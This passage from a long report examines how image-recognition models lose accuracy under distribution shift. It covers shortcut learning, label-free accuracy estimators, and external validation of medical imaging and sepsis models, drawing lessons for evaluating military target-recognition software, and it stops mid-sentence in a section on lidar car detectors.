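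If models rely on shortcuts, natural shifts can also reverse the trend, so that models that are more accurate on the original data are less accurate on the new data. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection to it. Suppose that digits have one of two labels, and that color indicates the right label for 90% of the original data but the wrong label for 90% of the new data. A model that uses only color is right 90% of the time on the original data and 10% of the time on the new data. A model that uses only shape might be right 75% of the time on both.

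*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports a test of this kind, in which standard methods stayed accurate where color had its usual link to the label but did poorly where the link was reversed. Adding another domain with the usual link left a large difference in accuracy between the worst domain and the typical one, while adding a domain with the reversed link made that difference much smaller. Similarly, if every launcher in a collection stands on concrete, adding more photographs like these won't teach a model to ignore the concrete.

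A shortcut alone may not be enough to reverse the line. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which they had artificially linked the label to the region. When the labels were correct, models with higher home accuracy still did better on the new images. They then corrupted labels with a probability of one half and trained models until they had memorized every label, including the wrong ones. Among those models, higher home accuracy went with lower accuracy on new images. When the researchers kept models from memorizing all the errors, for instance by stopping training early, the relationship stayed positive but was weaker. The experiment shows that the line can reverse, but such a high rate of bad labels would be unusual in a carefully prepared collection, so it does not show that reversals are common.

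### Forecasts from unlabeled images

Several methods for forecasting accuracy require only unlabeled images from the new conditions. The simplest, average confidence, uses the model's mean confidence on those images as the forecast. For the Air Force program whose confidence stayed around 90% while its accuracy was about 25%, the forecast would have been about 65 percentage points too high.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why performance forecasts based on a model's average confidence tend to be too optimistic. Average confidence in effect compares the model's output probabilities with its own answers, and no other set of answers, including the correct one, could match those probabilities more closely.

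Average thresholded confidence (ATC) adjusts for a model that is somewhat overconfident from the start. Suppose a model is wrong on 8% of its labeled validation images. The evaluator finds the confidence level that 8% of those images fall below, say 0.62. If 20% of the new images fall below 0.62, the evaluator predicts 80% accuracy.

Another approach compares two models trained separately. Where they give different answers, at least one must be wrong, so more disagreement suggests more errors. One version fits the line from *Accuracy on the Line* to rates of agreement, which can be measured without labels, and assumes that accuracy follows the same line. But models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, and Zang and colleagues warn that such agreement makes performance look better than it is.

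Zang and colleagues instead compare the model's outputs with the expected mix of labels, using a mathematical tool called optimal transport. Suppose 20% of the radar returns in training contained a target, and the detector now reports a target in 50% of them. If the true share is still 20%, at least 30% of the detector's outputs must be wrong, however confident it is. On radar measurements of a cargo ship and steel buoys, their method gave better estimates than the existing label-free methods they tried. The method assumes that the proportion of targets has stayed about the same. If the enemy has massed its ships and the true share is now 50%, all the detector's outputs might be correct.

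*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes importance weighting, which gives more weight to labeled test images that resemble images from the new conditions. Recalculating the clear-and-snow detector's accuracy for a snowy winter was a simple example of this method. The recalculation could not cover dust because none of the labeled images showed it.

| Method | What has to stay true | A change that would break it |
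|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | The model stays calibrated | A new sensor lowers accuracy but not confidence |
| Thresholded confidence | A given confidence score carries the same risk of error | A new variant of a familiar vehicle appears |
| Agreement between models | The models make different mistakes | Both models use the same misleading background cue |
| Optimal transport | Each type of object is as common as before | The enemy moves launchers into one district |
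| Importance weighting | The right answer for a given image is the same, and the labeled images cover the new conditions | Friendly forces start driving captured enemy trucks |

### Why no method works for every shift

The example of the captured trucks shows why no estimator can be universal. Suppose a model labels 300 trucks of one type as hostile. In May, enemy crews drive all 300, and the model is right every time. By July, friendly forces have captured 200 of them, so the model is right about only a third. If the images look the same in both months, the model's confidence, its agreement with other models and its mix of answers will also be the same. Any method that uses only this evidence, however many unlabeled images it has, must forecast the same accuracy for both months, and that forecast will be at least 33 percentage points off in one of them.

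In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) call predicting performance an ill-posed problem when the new distribution can differ from the old one in any way. Their method, designed for tabular data rather than images, assumes only that some single model could do well in both the old and the new conditions. They conclude that where no such model exists, no reweighting method can be expected to give an accurate estimate. This limit applies to May and July, because no model that sees only images could do well in both.

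An evaluator who uses a label-free estimate should therefore say which assumption it depends on and look for outside evidence that the assumption holds, because the unlabeled images alone can't establish that. For example, intelligence reports might show that the enemy has not moved its launchers.

### What ODP-Bench found

Experiments can show how often the assumptions hold in practice. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten estimators on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it measured how well each estimator ranked the models from best to worst. A rank correlation of 1 means the estimator put the models in the right order, 0 means its order was unrelated to the true one, and −1 means its order was exactly backwards. The table shows three of the stronger estimators and a weaker one, which uses the difference in average confidence between old and new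 images.

| Rank correlation | Artificially corrupted photos | Satellite images | Camera traps | Tumors | Chest X-rays, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence (ATC) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Agreement between models | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.51 | −0.64 | −0.53 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.85 |
| Difference in confidence | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.34 | −0.51 | −0.75 |

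Yu and colleagues counted an estimator as effective on a dataset if its rank correlation was above 0.7. Nine of the ten estimators were effective on the corrupted photos in the table, four on satellite images, two on tumor images and none on camera-trap photos. Earlier papers had mostly tested estimators on artificial corruptions such as added noise and blur, which made the estimators look more dependable than they are under natural shifts.

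The estimators did worst on three datasets in which a shortcut gives the wrong answer for the group being tested. In one, models learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently label blond men as not blond. Yu and colleagues attribute the failures largely to shortcuts, because the estimators did much better on subgroups without a strong shortcut. Optimal transport probably also scored strongly negative because it assumes that the mix of classes is unchanged, while each of these test groups contains only one class, such as ill patients.

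An estimator with a high score in this benchmark may still not meet an evaluator's needs. It could rank 90 models perfectly while overstating the accuracy of every one by 20 points. Its estimates would then be good enough for choosing among several contractors' models, but not for deciding whether one of them meets a requirement of 90% accuracy.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes much of the unreliability of existing methods to their reliance on evidence from only the model under evaluation. Its method adds a separate foundation model as a second source of evidence. This should help where the foundation model performs well in the new conditions, but an evaluator would need evidence that it does.

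### Confident errors on new variants

Armies regularly field new variants of old vehicles, and a model that recognizes launchers should still classify a new variant as a launcher. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) tested the civilian equivalent in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*. They trained image classifiers to name broad categories using only some of the subtypes in each, then tested them on the others. For instance, a model might learn "vehicle" from airplanes and cars and then have to classify a ship.

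On three of the four image collections, accuracy in identifying the broad category fell by 29 to 40 percentage points for the new subtypes, while average confidence fell by only 7 to 16. On the fourth, which contains animal and plant species, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points and confidence by 2 to 4. The man-made objects are perhaps the closest to military vehicles. One standard network's accuracy on these objects fell from 84% to 45%, but its average confidence fell only from 88% to 72%.

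When Su and colleagues blurred or added noise to images of familiar subtypes until accuracy had fallen as much as it did for new subtypes, confidence fell by 17 points on average, compared with 10 for new subtypes. A confidence monitor that gives a warning in fog may therefore give little warning when the enemy fields a new vehicle in clear weather.

This weakens any rule based on a confidence threshold. Suppose a system shows the operator every identification with at least 80% confidence and sends the rest to an analyst. The following figures are invented, except that the overall accuracies, 91% and 61%, match those of one network in the study.

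| 1,000 images of | Above the threshold | Wrong among those | Error rate shown to operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar variants | 850 | 34 | 4% |
| New variants | 700 | 210 | 30% |

An evaluator who chose the threshold on familiar variants would have told the operator to expect an error rate of 4%. Raising the threshold would remove some of the errors, but it would also reject more correct answers, because the confidence scores now separate correct answers from errors less well. Averaged over all thresholds, the error rate among accepted answers rose by a factor of 2.3 to 18 in the experiments.

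Su and colleagues rescaled the confidence scores using held-out images of familiar subtypes, but this recalibration helped only partly. For the man-made objects, the average difference between confidence and accuracy fell to 1.6 points on familiar subtypes but only from 26.5 to 18.7 on new ones. Using confidence to flag new subtypes also worked poorly. On three of the test sets, a cutoff that flagged 5% of familiar images caught only 12% to 16% of images of new subtypes.

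More varied training data reduced overconfidence. Models stayed well calibrated on new subtypes of categories that had many subtypes in training, such as dogs, which had 117. When Su and colleagues increased the number of subtypes per category from one to four while keeping the number of images per category fixed, the extra calibration error on new subtypes fell from 31 points to 23. A developer with a fixed budget for photographs would probably do better to cover more variants of a launcher than to take more pictures of one. The experiments covered classification of ordinary photographs, so the effect on detectors or radar images is unknown.

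### How robust are large pretrained models?

CLIP, a foundation model trained on captioned internet images, did well on sketches, paintings and cartoons that older classifiers trained on photographs often misclassified. The internet contains many such images, so CLIP's training data may have included them. Its results therefore may not show that foundation models avoid these problems.

Earlier researchers found that CLIP still did well after they removed near-copies of the test images from its training data, but at least 11 million other artworks remained. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed nearly all artworks. They labeled 19,000 training images by hand, used some of them to train a classifier to separate photographs from artworks, and applied it to about 200 million images. Using a strict setting, they kept 57 million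 images, almost all of them photographs. They trained one CLIP model on these and another on a random mixture of the same size, of which an estimated 8% to 14% were artworks.

| Accuracy on cleaned test sets | Photographs | Artworks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Trained on the random mixture | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP trained only on photographs was less than half as accurate on artworks as CLIP trained with artworks included. It was slightly more accurate on photographs, so the loss was specific to the missing domain. On most artwork test sets, the photograph-only model reached about 40% of the other model's accuracy, and this ratio was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore expect the result to hold for larger training sets, though they did not test any.

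*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* followed up in 2025 with two tests of a ready-made CLIP model. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP was less accurate on datasets further from ImageNet, with a correlation of −0.76 between distance and accuracy across 33 datasets. This distance combined how unfamiliar the images and class names were. The image part alone had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.10), so an evaluator shouldn't assume a model will be accurate on images just because such a measure places them close to the training data.

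The other test made CLIP "unlearn" a benchmark of paintings, sketches and similar images. Average accuracy on the 33 datasets fell from 51.1% to 45.5%, while a control model that had the same extra training without the unlearning scored 49.7%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also fell by about three points relative to the control, so some of the loss probably came from general damage to the model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues provide cleaner evidence because they trained each model from scratch.

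Pretraining still helps. In Su and colleagues' study, pretraining on ImageNet cut the extra calibration error on new subtypes from 19 points to 13. Yu and colleagues found that three of the four best label-free estimators, all except agreement between models, ranked models better when the models had started from CLIP rather than from ordinary supervised training. None of these experiments used the strongest general-purpose models of 2026, so the size of the benefit for those models is uncertain.

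Broad robustness scores can also hide differences between conditions. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 image classifiers on generated pictures with 14 kinds of change, including snow, fog and dust, at five levels of severity. The models ranked differently depending on the kind of change and sometimes on its severity. In a separate check with weather effects, one classifier stayed at around 95% accuracy through the milder levels and then declined, most steeply in fog.

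## Medical imaging: what testing at new hospitals revealed

No method of predicting a model's performance from unlabeled images works for every kind of shift, so medical researchers also test finished models at hospitals that took no part in developing them. In these tests, called external validation, they run the unchanged model on the new hospital's patients and compare its output with the diagnoses. Internal tests use new patients from the training hospitals.

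A doctor could partly judge an older prediction formula by reading it, and medical guidelines called for researchers to list every variable and publish its weight. Doctors can't judge a neural network with millions of parameters this way. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, knew of no earlier study that had tested whether radiology neural networks worked at outside hospitals, and they warned that clinicians might overestimate a system's accuracy. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, say that reporting guidelines for medical AI now call for external testing.

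Most of these studies report the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the score at which the model raises an alarm, so a model can keep its AUC at a new hospital and still raise far too many alarms there.

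### A pneumonia detector at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same kind of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both training and test data, and the pneumonia models never trained on the Indiana images.

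| AUC, by training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital model did worse at the other hospital than at its own. Neither model had a statistically significant drop in Indiana, but the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to detect a modest drop.

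The 0.931 for the model trained on both hospitals is odd, because the same model got only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. The reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. In the pooled test set, roughly 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the other images came from the NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and simply scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. For a random pair of one sick and one healthy patient,

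$$\text{AUC} \approx \underbrace{0.92 \times 0.80}_{\text{ranked correctly}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\underbrace{(0.92 \times 0.20 + 0.08 \times 0.80)}_{\text{same hospital, so tied}} \approx 0.86.$$

Zech and colleagues ran this trivial program and got 0.861, higher than any of their networks got on a single hospital's patients.

A network can learn the same trick without anyone intending it. If a third of the images that look like they came from Mount Sinai are positive, and almost none of those that look like they came from NIH are, the network can lower its error by raising the score of every image that looks like Mount Sinai's. This also works on the pooled test set, which has the same imbalance, but it doesn't help in Indiana, where all the patients come from one place.

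Much of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 arose because the internal score was too high, so it does not show that the model got much worse in Indiana. Its 0.815 was the highest of the three models' scores there.

### How the investigators caught the shortcut

The trick works only if a network can tell the hospitals apart, so Zech and colleagues trained one to do so. It correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. They then divided each of 100 NIH images into a grid of 49 regions. On average, about 36 of the regions were each enough for the network to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right were especially strong clues, but the network could identify the hospital without them.

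Using images from only one hospital would not have solved the problem. Another neural network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those of its inpatient wards without error. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Zech and colleagues noticed the reversal only when they inspected the images by hand.

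A model that can recognize which hospital an image came from may not use that information to predict pneumonia. To test whether it does, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
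|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the internal and external scores nearly matched. Making the rates unequal raised the internal score in every case, while the Indiana score was lower. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they rest on only 39 cases, but the internal gains are well beyond chance, and only the link between hospital and disease could have produced them.

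A defense contractor could build the same flaw into a target recognizer by taking most of its launcher images from one satellite and most of its truck images from another. Testing on vehicles left out of training would not expose the flaw if the test set had the same imbalance. An evaluator can ask for a separate score on each sensor, and should be suspicious if the pooled score is higher than every individual score.

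### COVID-19 detectors that recognized where an image came from

In early 2020, researchers who wanted to train COVID-19 detectors had few X-rays of infected patients. Many combined a public collection of COVID-19 images, gathered from scientific papers and websites, with older X-rays of other patients from a different source. This was an extreme form of the imbalance in the pneumonia data. Every image from the first source was positive and every image from the second was negative, so a model could get every answer right by recognizing the source.

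DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a COVID-19 X-ray detector using 408 COVID-19 images and a collection of 112,120 NIH images. It did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. They also trained a detector on the Valencia images, expecting it to learn fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from one region. It also did well on images from its own source and poorly on the first detector's data.

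DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the gap. A simpler network and a basic statistical classifier had the same gap, so the size of the network did not explain it. Concept shift was another possible explanation, because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs. The researchers relabeled the Spanish images so that only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, and the gap remained.

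To find out which parts of the X-rays the detectors relied on, the researchers made saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to the output. The method gradually blends a reference X-ray into the one being examined and tracks how the model's output responds to each pixel as it changes. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the left-right markers, and arrows that someone had drawn on the published figures.

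A saliency map shows which parts of an image affect a model's output, but not what changes would reverse its answer. DeGrave and colleagues therefore trained a pair of generative networks to redraw COVID-negative X-rays so that they looked positive, and the reverse. The images redrawn as positive had cloudier lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but the networks often altered markers and borders too. The detectors usually classified the redrawn images as the opposite class.

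Finally, the researchers edited images by hand. They took one X-ray from a healthy patient and one from a patient with COVID-19, and swapped only the left-right markers. The model's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the healthy patient and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the infected one. Out of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, at most a handful had as large an effect. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually were in the COVID-19 images, also raised the odds sharply.

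Defense evaluators can use this sequence of checks on any image model they can run repeatedly. The swap test needs only the model's outputs and some image editing, so a contractor does not have to hand over the model's parameters. However, someone has to guess which cue matters. The saliency maps help with that, but they require access to the model's internals.

Methods that train a model to ignore differences between sources would not have fixed these detectors. When source and disease coincide exactly, removing everything that reveals the source also removes everything that reveals the disease.

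External validation can miss shortcuts too. The patient's position and the direction of the X-ray beam varied with COVID-19 status in both collections that DeGrave and colleagues used, so these cues could also raise a model's score at a new hospital. They concluded that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their detectors' performance, less than the external score suggests. Zech and colleagues give a similar example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It might pass a test at every hospital in the country and still miss emergency department patients who have not yet been treated and need the tube.

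A launcher detector could likewise rely on the support vehicles that usually park near launchers. Testing it at more sites would not reveal this if crews parked the same way at all of them. Evaluators would have to test it on images of a launcher without those vehicles.

### How often performance falls, and by how much

The two X-ray studies describe well-investigated failures, so they can't show how common failure is. For *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (2022), Yu, Mohajer and Eng searched the medical literature from January 2015 to April 2021 for every deep-learning model that had an external test, and found 86 models in 83 studies. Ridley's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* gives the full breakdown.

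| Change in AUC on external data | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 24.4% |
| Fell by at least 0.05 but less than 0.10 | 24.4% |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 46.5% |
| Rose by at least 0.05 but less than 0.10 | 3.5% |
| Rose by 0.10 or more | 1.1% |

A drop from 0.90 to 0.80 would mean the model wrongly ranks one pair of patients in five instead of one in ten. About a quarter of the models lost at least that much, while about half changed little or improved. Counting even the smallest losses, 81% did worse on the external data, but many of those differences are probably noise, since the external datasets were usually much smaller.

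The review is better evidence than WILDS of how often models lose performance, because models did not have to fail to be included. It is still not a random sample. The review lists possible publication bias as a limitation, and developers whose models failed at a second hospital may well have kept the results private. Some of the improvements may also have come from test data leaking into training or from unrepresentative patients. Yu, Mohajer and Eng found no study characteristic associated with larger or smaller losses, so a hospital could not have used their results to predict how a model it bought would perform.

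Newer evidence is consistent with this but limited. Suleman and colleagues looked for studies from 2022 to mid-2025 that tested models on CT or MRI scans both internally and externally, and only six met their criteria. The median AUC fell by about 0.03 from internal to external testing. Their summary contains at least one error (it lists a study of the nasopharynx as prostate cancer detection), so its figures need some caution.

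One of the six shows how the AUC can obscure a rise in false alarms. A model for detecting neck fractures had a sensitivity (the share of fractures it found) of 85% in internal testing and 86% in external testing on older trauma patients. Its specificity (the share of patients without fractures it correctly cleared) fell from 94% to 70%, which means false alarms rose from 6 to 30 per 100 such patients. The external test included only 50 patients with fractures and 50 without, so the figures are rough.

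### A sepsis model that did worse than its developer reported

Epic Systems, a large American vendor of electronic health records, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model uses patient records rather than images and recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. It is relevant here because hundreds of hospitals were using it before independent researchers published a thorough test.

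Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a University of Michigan study, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

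Epic's sepsis model was probably less accurate than claimed mainly because of how Epic had defined and dated sepsis, rather than because of distribution shift. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognize, and when. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after treatment had begun. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it measured something of little use to a hospital.

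A similar problem can arise in target recognition. If a test set labels only the vehicles that analysts had already spotted, evaluators will learn little about whether the software can find the ones analysts miss, which may be the reason for buying it. Evaluators should ask who labeled the test set and when.

Later tests at other hospitals support the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model, covering 11 sites, and found an average AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. However, Epic's model for patients who are getting worse on the ward averaged 0.79 in outside tests, almost the same as Epic's own figure of 0.80, so not all of the vendor's figures were too high.

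In 2022, Epic released a second sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the model in live use at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it this way. The new model performed better than the old one at all four.

| Second sepsis model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
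|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged stays with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The thresholds differ greatly even though the product is the same. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to run its own validation before relying on the model. More than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025, according to Epic.

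### Breast screening: where AI has held up

The best results for medical imaging AI come from mammography, which uses breast X-rays to look for early cancer. In much of Europe two radiologists read every image, and a radiologist shortage gives hospitals a reason to let software do part of the work.

The largest randomized trial, MASAI, assigned 105,934 Swedish women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. In the AI group, software sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results: screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, with a specificity of 98.5% in both. Lund University's *AI support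 in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI support.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. News reports described this as a 12% reduction, but the uncertainty ranges from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Because even an 18% increase is below the 20% limit set in advance, the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse by this measure, but it did not show that it was better.

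Studies outside Sweden found similar results. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.7 without. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In Aberdeen, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) used AI as an extra check on routine screening for 10,889 women (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). It flagged 1,345 women whom the usual readers had cleared. Radiologists reviewed these cases, called back 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found.

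These studies had several protections that the COVID-19 detectors and the first sepsis model lacked. The Swedish trial used software trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The trial also used one type of mammography machine. In Aberdeen, the hospital postponed all hardware and software changes to its machines during the study, because earlier work there had suggested that such changes could affect the AI. The alert thresholds were also based on the hospital's own past images.

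Most importantly, a radiologist read every mammogram in the Swedish trial and could therefore catch a cancer that the AI had scored as low-risk. Having a human in charge is not enough by itself, since doctors also decided how to respond to the sepsis alerts. But those alerts were usually false and added to the doctors' other work, whereas radiologists would have read the mammograms anyway.

None of the trials removed these protections one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed. The task is also unusually favorable because mammograms are taken in standard positions, with the patient's cooperation, on equipment the hospital controls. A military program could copy the local thresholds and the independent human reader, but it could not prevent changes in the enemy's equipment and surroundings.

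### A threshold from 2016 in a clinic of 2023

Google's mammography system shows what can happen when equipment and patients do change. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested it on stored images of 115,973 British women from 2015 and 2016. The system found 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but had slightly lower specificity. In 2023 they ran it at 12 London sites, where it read each new mammogram without affecting anyone's care.

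The researchers had set the AI's threshold on the older images, and it was too low from the start. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They did not have to retrain the model because it still ranked the images as well, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods.

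Kelly and colleagues had seen some sign of this in the stored images. The system recalled 6.3% of women scanned on an older machine and 10.9% of those scanned on a newer model from the same manufacturer. An evaluator could easily have treated the two machines as one condition.

They caught the excess recalls quickly because counting recalls requires no diagnosis and human readers were working on the same images. If only the patients had changed, the humans' recall rate would probably have risen too. A loss of sensitivity would be much harder to spot. In the last four weeks, the two services screened about 1,400 women a week and found cancer in about 11 of them. If the AI's sensitivity for those cancers fell from 90% to 75%, it would miss fewer than two more a week, which is well within ordinary variation.

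De Vries and colleagues suggest checking the AI with breast phantoms, artificial objects that imitate tissue, whenever a hospital changes its imaging equipment. A phantom doesn't change, so a change in the AI's output must come from the equipment or the software. Military testers could similarly keep a few well-documented vehicles at a fixed site and photograph them after every sensor update, though this would not detect changes in the enemy's vehicles.

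In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 691 medical devices that use AI or machine learning by late 2023, according to a count cited by Suleman and colleagues. After clearance, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally requires a new review, unless it follows a plan that the FDA approved in advance, an option that Congress created in 2022. These rules are a poor way to detect drift. A cancer missed because of a new scanner looks like any other missed cancer, and neither rule requires manufacturers to measure accuracy at each hospital that buys their product, which leaves much of that work to the hospitals.

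### Why medicine could find these failures

All of this evidence depends on eventually learning the correct diagnosis. In British screening that can take more than three years, because a missed cancer may not be found until the next appointment. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system detected 91.3% of cancers when they counted only those caught by the original screening, but 54.1% when they followed the women for 39 months and included cancers that appeared later. A military unit often has only the equivalent of the first figure. It may learn what a vehicle was if someone inspects the wreck, but it seldom learns how many vehicles its software missed.

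Medicine also has many hospitals that do the same job with different patients and machines. One sepsis model's scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across hospitals, and a researcher with a single hospital could not have seen that range. Most armies have only a few test ranges, which makes this kind of variation harder to detect.

Finally, outsiders could run the tests. DeGrave and colleagues used only public X-ray collections. The Michigan researchers worked for a customer that had both Epic's scores and the patients' later records, and they were free to publish a result that embarrassed the vendor. Patel and colleagues found 22 such studies of Epic's products, covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. A military customer that found a similar discrepancy might not be allowed to disclose it.

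## Automated driving: new places, bad weather and limits on use

Developers of automated cars can't choose the weather or the vehicles other people drive. They have less control over conditions than hospitals do, and in that respect their evidence is closer to the military case. The evidence includes benchmark scores, crash records from hundreds of millions of miles driven on public roads, and the findings of a regulator that can demand a company's internal documents.

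### Noticing an object and locating it

How much accuracy a model loses in new conditions depends on its task. Koh and colleagues built an image-recognition test from BDD100K, a collection of 80,000 dashcam images from tens of thousands of drivers. Models had to predict nine yes-or-no labels for each image, such as whether it showed a bus, a pedestrian or a traffic light. A model trained on roughly equal numbers of daytime and non-daytime images was 87.1% accurate on a similar mix and 89.7% accurate on non-daytime images alone. A model trained on New York images was 87.9% accurate on images from New York and 86.9% accurate on images from California.

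This is weak evidence that driving models cope well with darkness and new places. About half of the first model's training images were taken outside daytime. Neither comparison controls for difficulty, and every correct "no" about a rarely present object raises the score. The task is also easy, because a pair of tail lights is enough to show that a car is there. Drawing an accurate box around a car at night is harder. Koh and colleagues think this difference explains why earlier studies did find worse results outside daytime for detection and for segmentation (labeling every pixel in an image).

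A military buyer should therefore ask how the output will be used. Software that sends an analyst any image with a truck in it only has to recognize that a truck is present. If the software passes a position to a weapon, it also has to locate the truck, and a good score on recognizing trucks is little evidence of how well it locates them.

### German cars and American cars

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020), Wang, Chen and colleagues used five public driving datasets, training detectors on one and testing them on others. The detectors used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to draw a three-dimensional box around each car. The German dataset, KITTI, came from clear daytime drives around Karlsruhe. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recorded another of the datasets in Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View in several kinds of weather.

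The metric was average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more cars with fewer false alarms. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than 70% of the total volume the two boxes covered. On unobstructed cars within 30 meters in Waymo's data, a detector trained on that data scored 85.3%, while one trained on KITTI scored 11.9%.

The KITTI detector did better, at 45.2%, when the researchers compared the boxes only from above, ignoring height. Geometry helps explain the difference. If a predicted box lies inside the true one and each of its sides is a fraction s of the correct length, the overlap is

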